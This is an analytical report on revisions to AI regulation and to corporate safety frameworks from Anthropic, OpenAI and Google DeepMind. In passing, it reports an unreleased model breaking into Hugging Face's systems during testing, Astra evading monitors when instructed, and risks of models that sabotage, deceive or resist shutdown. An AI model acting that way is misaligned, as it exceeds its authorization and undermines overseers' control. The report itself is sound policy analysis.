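On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection law, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Article 22 banned most fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The new rules allow many more of them, with safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as reported in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

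Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK change is not retroactive. Existing systems are not grandfathered, though, because the new rules apply to a company's decisions, whatever the age of the system behind them. A lender that has used the same software since 2024 would presumably answer for a refusal in January 2026 under the old article and for one in March under the new rules.

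Because the UK loosened its rule, companies with existing systems benefited immediately and had little need of a transition period. The people those systems make decisions about had relied on the old rule, and from 5 February they had less protection against a fully automated refusal. Debates about transition periods mostly concern what companies and departments have invested, but when a rule is weakened, members of the public would benefit from advance notice. The regulator opened its consultation on guidance about the new rules on 31 March, nearly eight weeks after they took effect.

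### Does grandfathering reward old systems and rushed launches?

In principle, exempting systems already in use rewards organizations for keeping them, especially high-impact systems, which would have the most duties under the new rules. The exemption can also discourage improvements. A Canadian department can keep a weak model in a 2018 system without complying with the Directive, but it must comply if it switches to a more accurate model, because that upgrades the system's analytical capabilities.

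The best evidence comes from environmental law, where US rules have long set stricter limits for new power plants and cars than for old ones. Stavins (2006) argued in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment and can, under some conditions, leave pollution higher than it would be with no new rule. The effect should be weaker for software because it needs frequent updates, vendors stop supporting old versions, and better products appear every year. But Canada's test lets a department patch, retrain and rehost an old system without losing the exemption, which removes some of the pressure to replace it.

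The incentive to rush depends on the cut-off date. Canada's Directive took effect on 1 April 2019 but covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. For a year, departments knew the rules and could still acquire an exempt system. It is hard to tell whether any hurried to do so, because exempt systems don't need a published AIA. Bitar and colleagues found that departments were slow to automate decisions in those years, which is evidence against a large rush but doesn't rule out a few early purchases.

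The 2023 amendments left departments much less to gain from acquiring a system before the rules changed. A department that acquired one just before 25 April 2023 had six months longer to comply than one that acquired it just after, but both had to comply. The 2025 questionnaire created a smaller opportunity to benefit from timing. The Secretariat kept the old version available until 31 December 2025 to ease the change, and a department with a system like the invented one could have reached a lower impact level by finishing its assessment on the old form.

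The incentive is larger in the EU, but its effect isn't known yet. If the cut-off did move with the duties, a provider of hiring software has until December 2027 to release a product that it can sell to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A product with that restriction may lose customers within a few years, so some providers will decide the exemption is of little use. Providers with stable products and customers who are slow to change have more reason to use it.

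## How has Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In the largest revision, in February 2026, it withdrew a promise to pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Anthropic can amend the policy itself, whereas a company covered by the EU AI Act can time a product launch around a deadline but cannot move the deadline.

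### The original design

The first version, dated 19 September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models several generations away would require.

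Under the policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In an "extreme emergency", however, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

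Anthropic hoped that the thresholds would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It already suspected that no company could meet the later requirements alone. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough for those requirements to apply, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help. So from the start, Anthropic's ability to keep its promise depended partly on what governments did.

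### How Anthropic amends the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board of directors approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. The trust cannot veto a change, and the public has no right to advance notice or to comment.

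These rules are the same in version 3.4, but Anthropic has reduced what they apply to. Version 1.0 named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could act on its own. Anthropic later switched to other tasks without amending the policy, and acknowledged in October 2024 that on one reading the old text had required an amendment. Version 2.0 stopped prescribing particular tests, so Anthropic can now change tests without amending the policy. Version 3.0 moved many safety goals into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy does not require a board vote to change those goals.

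Anthropic's policy page provides redlines, which mark every addition and deletion, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. It provides none for version 2.1, or for 2.0 and 3.0, the two versions that changed the policy most.

The table sorts the main changes by their effect on the company's duties, which is not always how Anthropic described them.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
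| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI that advances AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert input | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; fewer fixed testing rules; wider competitor clause | "ASL" refers to safeguards, not models |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
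| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Roadmap; regular Risk Reports | No promise to pause; stronger future security only recommended | Which commitments depend on rivals |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | None | Probably, no separate internal reviewers for Risk Reports | AI research threshold; freedom to pause |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust approves external reviewers and can request a review | None | None |
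| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Weapons threshold covers less extreme harm | Weapons threshold requires more capable AI; fewer updates between Risk Reports | Terminology |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Company must disclose that it has redacted something | Fewer staff see full Risk Reports; reports can be 30 days out of date | AI research threshold; reviewers can split a report |

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

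When it issued version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous.

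The new version relaxed two of the rules that the company had broken. It doubled the evaluation interval to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin, which was meant to ensure that a model was still well short of a dangerous threshold when tested. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. Canadian officials gave much the same reason for reviewing their directive less often. The reason is plausible, and people often learn that a rule is badly designed only when they try to follow it. But when a company relaxes a rule just after breaking it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has learned that the rule was flawed or is excusing the breach.

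Version 2.0 also widened the competitor clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to rivals' actions. The earlier version was an emergency exception that required an imminent global catastrophe. According to a footnote by Williams and Freund, Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This change made the promise to pause depend on competitors' behaviour, but the change log does not include it among the "most notable changes" in version 2.0.

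Version 2.2 changed a single footnote, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a very capable foreign state. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.

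Anthropic argued that the old wording addressed the wrong danger. The weapons threat that concerned it was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. In its view, this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. For the AI research threshold, it worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft. These arguments may be right, but none of them depends on events in May 2025, so the company could have made them when it wrote version 2.0. If its defences against insiders fell short of the old standard, the amendment allowed it to avoid a delay.

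### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. For four dangerous capabilities, it separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
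|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that misuse or theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make new kinds of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument, holding even against well-resourced attackers |
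| Sabotaging important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Security research, close monitoring of AI development, tests of models' behaviour, Risk Reports with external review | Strong arguments covering attacks by leading states, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

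Some of the recommendations used to be commitments. One is Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a standard designed to stop states from stealing model weights. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard but had weakened its commitment to adding stronger ones later.

Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which was a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's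 sabotage risks anyway, so it had already done much of the work the threshold would have required. The remaining threshold, AI that could compress two years of progress into one, is much higher.

In return for these changes, Anthropic took on new duties to publish information. The Roadmap sets dated but non-binding goals for security, safeguards and model behaviour, and the company has committed to publicly grading its progress towards them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. Each report must explain whether and why the models' benefits justify their risks, even where rivals' models pose similar dangers.

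If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust more power over a single risky decision than over the policy itself, because it cannot stop the board from amending the policy to remove the requirement for its approval.

Anthropic must obtain external review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that outside researchers cannot judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing criticism.

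An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to delay. It covers three situations.

- If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay if necessary.
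- If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs.

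### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic presented the problem as one of collective action. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. This kind of evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act, and US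 politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

A single company might also be unable to reach the highest safety levels. RAND had concluded that its top security standard, Level 5, was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

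### Did Anthropic withdraw the promise when it began to cost something?

Anthropic's own account partly supports this criticism. The company wrote that it had met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs" and that this might not be true of higher levels. It kept its promise to pause while that was manageable and withdrew it before the harder part began. Such a promise is useful mainly when it is hard to keep, because that is when a company would otherwise be likely to continue.

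The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself whether the argument is good. Williams and Freund added that breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They thought a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies going ahead would not provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without publishing more in exchange.

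Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

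He is right about the text, which had included the competitor clause in some form since 2023 and in a broad form since 2024. But Anthropic put the promise in the policy's opening sentence and, according to Williams and Freund, the exception in a footnote. They fault the company for not correcting people who took the promise as binding. Before lowering its safeguards under the clause, Anthropic also had to point to a rival without equivalent protection and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 keeps part of that burden. A Risk Report that relies on what rivals are doing must compare their safeguards with Anthropic's and describe the company's efforts to get governments to regulate.

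Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more positively. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still thought the company could have bound itself further with little downside, for example by guaranteeing a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

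Their argument for honesty is good, because a promise that nobody expects the company to keep misleads the public. That is a reason to replace the promise, but it does not settle who should decide that a promise has become unrealistic. Anthropic's managers proposed the change and its board approved it. The other companies whose behaviour supposedly made the promise unworkable did not have to provide any evidence, and neither the public nor the trust could have stopped the change.

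### Four amendments in four and a half months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while Canada has revised its directive three times since 2019.

Two of the amendments dealt with the AI research threshold. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' output. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a measure of progress by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, because two years' growth would fit into one. In the change log for version 3.1, Anthropic describes the amendments as mostly clarifications but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this definition.

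In version 3.4, Anthropic then decided that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only keep progress from slowing, however much they contribute, because the overall pace is not accelerating. This makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process in which AI improves AI. However, AI could do a large share of the company's research without triggering the strictest duties under this part of the definition. A separate part covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

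Anthropic made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Version 3.0 covered AI that could significantly help expert teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but the AI must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It is hard to say which change matters more. In October 2026, the Roadmap still used the old definition.

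The change log mentions some other changes between versions 3.0 and 3.4 only vaguely. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, but Anthropic now only has to ask for internal feedback. Anthropic also had to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model posed significant new risks of any kind covered by the thresholds. That requirement now covers only risks from misaligned AI or automated research, so a new internal model that was better at designing weapons would not trigger it.

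Other amendments increased outside scrutiny. From April, the trust could demand an external review and had to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. The company has therefore used its freedom to amend the policy to add duties as well as reduce them. But most of the tightening concerned who sees or checks its reports, and none of it restored a limit on what Anthropic may build or release.

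### What Anthropic has delivered under version 3

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and another in August 2026. No model yet required an external review, but the company arranged one as a trial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the section of the first report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding does not imply that METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as discussed in an updated review. METR had seen unpublished material and could disagree with Anthropic in public, which the old policy had not made a regular practice.

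The August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2 as well as public ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test related to replacing Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Without Risk Reports, the public might not have learned of Model 2. He adds that the August report describes the situation on 15 July, which he considers a long time ago given the pace of AI. Anthropic had introduced the rule allowing this delay one week before that date.

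In October, Anthropic went beyond what the policy required. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

The results on the Roadmap are mixed.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
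| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two launched |
| Report on policies for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a prototype for extremely secure research | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Check that models follow the company's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired 19 October |
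| Find more serious jailbreaks than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and it built an automated system to compete with them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outside contests had taken weeks or months.

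Anthropic had less success with its goal on published principles. It had planned to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It did so at first but stopped checking routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which goals would be more useful (Anthropic, 2026).

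The company has committed to trying not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In each case it gave a reason other than inability, such as moving staff to more urgent security work when it postponed the prototype. Outsiders cannot easily check these reasons, but they can check the wording of the goals, because Anthropic keeps an archive of former goals with their dates and outcomes. The archive makes changes to these non-binding goals easier to follow than the rewrite of the policy itself.

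### The statement of November 2026 and the pause

On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The signatories accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (November 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

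The criticism came as Anthropic's policy was apparently starting to apply at a higher level of capability. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that part was the AI research threshold, the appendix on competitors would matter for the first time. Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead, but not if a careless rival was close behind.

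Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive addressed the accusation of racing, though he may not have meant to answer the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that leading the field lets a company pull others towards safer practices, but acknowledged that being ahead also speeds everyone up. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he now wanted the industry to slow down. He proposed legislation that would include independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development. This partly does what Williams and Freund had called for in the spring, when they argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

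The pause in general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November, is evidence against the view, in the dispute over version 3.0, that Anthropic would never accept the disadvantages of holding back once it had withdrawn its promise. But the pause covers only releases, whereas the original promise also covered development. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to invoke the competitor clause or publish an amendment before resuming releases with inadequate safeguards.

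## How have OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks?

OpenAI has rewritten its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, once since December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times since May 2024. Both companies have revised their frameworks less often than Anthropic, which has amended its policy eight times. But a framework that is rarely revised can fall behind the models it covers. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model so capable that the Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for it.

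### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its safety framework on 18 December 2023 as a "living document". OpenAI used it to track four kinds of dangerous capability: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework followed on 15 April 2025. The company explained that its models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards, and that its frequent releases required more automated testing. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

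Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical if it would create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

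OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI dropped it. The company said that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with its own part through usage rules and investigations of influence campaigns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He has a point, because Version 1 had set the Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that persuasive could surely do severe harm, so persuasion more likely failed the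 test of immediate or irreversible harm.

A year later, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Readers now need both documents to learn which risks the company manages.

Version 2 also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new class of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI reasoned that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, remain high. Version 2 also split up model autonomy. Self-improvement stayed a tracked category, but the ability to act for long periods without direction, or to self-copy and resist shutdown, moved to the research categories because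 OpenAI did not think it understood those threats well enough.

OpenAI also changed how it checks safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. It lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it added protection against the model itself causing harm during large-scale use inside the company.

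*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two texts, judged the new structure more sensible. It also called the framework a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, an omission that became important the following year.

### The first Critical model

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

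Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set out new safeguards and promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

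Under the new safeguards, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

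On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The company released the model two days later.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. It paused much of its work on Astra but did not halt development completely. It could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards in August, because the framework does not require them to be in any particular document. But version 2 lists many security practices for High models and none for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard while developing the model, then judged by itself whether the model met it.

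Outsiders had no earlier text to check that judgment against. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework doesn't specify what rate would be sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try. OpenAI considered the release safe partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

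The thresholds themselves worked better. A definition from April 2025 led OpenAI to delay a valuable product 16 months later and initially limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

By 28 September, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run could continue. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a still unfinished framework to codify this. It is unclear whether that framework will be version 3 of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document, and no version 3 seems to have appeared since.

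### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and version 2.0 on 4 February 2025. The second version added ways to deal with deceptive models, which Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described as models that might one day trick people into giving up control.

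Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, released on 22 September 2025, introduced its first threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded oversight of models that Google uses internally, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about similar risks. However, Google treats its threshold as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

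In the same revision, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. A threshold for only the worst threats can miss lesser ones. Version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, added a lower class of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that it was still the latest version in late September.

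Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now has seven thresholds. It recommends security levels for five of them, based on the RAND scale for protecting model weights.

| Threshold | Class | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Helps make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with severe harm | Critical | 2+ |
| The same, with significant harm | Tracked | None specified |
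| Helps with high-impact cyberattacks | Critical | 2+ |
| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Critical | 2+ |
| Can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Tracked | None specified |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Critical | 3 |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI | Critical | 4 |

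Google added Level 2+ to the scale. It extends RAND's Level 2 with protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, for example through background checks and staff who look for insider threats. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. But Google only recommends these levels and can proceed with weaker security if it judges that security adequate.

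The change on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is harder to classify. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated its misalignment thresholds as Critical, but they were only illustrative and had no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaces them with a single Tracked threshold. Once a model passes it, Google must now carry out periodic risk assessments, including for high-risk internal use, but does not have to write the safety case that a Critical threshold would require.

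The outside assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tier and the higher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and found little external accountability. The governance section is one paragraph long and names no committee or official. OpenAI's framework at least identifies who recommends, who decides and who can overrule the decision.

### How competitor clauses work

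A competitor clause rests on an argument about marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with few safeguards, criminals can use that one, and a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm. But each company could then cite another's low standards to justify lowering its own.

OpenAI added its clause in version 2. It works in five steps.

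1. Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. It assesses whether lowering its own safeguards in that area would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If so, it may not lower them.
4. It publicly acknowledges the change.
5. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

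The clause does not name a decision-maker, so the usual process presumably applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The chief executive may also decide without the group.

The fifth step sets a low minimum, because a company can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The third step is the stronger limit, but OpenAI does the assessment itself.

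OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival is careless, and OpenAI might never have to announce a change.

Google DeepMind considers rivals in its ordinary risk assessment rather than in a separate clause. For misuse, it may consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. Security can count as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For models that accelerate AI research, the framework mentions rivals only in connection with security, not deployment safeguards.

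Anthropic rewrote its clause in version 3.0, and the comparison below uses its current policy.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A similar public model has weaker safeguards, or similar models have no better security | The case for going ahead relies on rivals posing similar dangers |
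| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, presumably; board of directors can reverse | An unnamed "governance function" | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals |
| What the company must publish | The change, and information showing that it is still more protective | Nothing specified | A comparison of safeguards and an account of its efforts to get regulation |
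| Minimum that remains | More protection than the rival, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | A risk that Google judges acceptable | The company's own plan, including ASL-3 protections against some weapons |

No company seems to have openly invoked a competitor clause. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI relied on the strength of its own safeguards rather than a rival's weakness. Anthropic had a broad competitor clause when it decided that competition made its promise to pause unworkable, but it withdrew the promise instead of using the clause. Google DeepMind could lower its safeguards because of a rival without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence that it hasn't.

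### Have the frameworks become stricter?

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified or reorganized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; protection against misaligned models in internal use; research on models that cheat in tests or undermine safeguards | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological risks only researched; some autonomy risks only researched; fewer safety drills; competitor clause | Criteria for tracking a risk; "low" and "medium" levels removed |
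| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Measures against deceptive models | Not listed | Procedure for deploying models open to misuse |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Manipulation threshold; wider oversight of internal use | Not listed | Definitions of thresholds; risk assessment |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower weapons threshold; assessments of misalignment; Level 2+ security | None listed | Governance; glossary; risk management |

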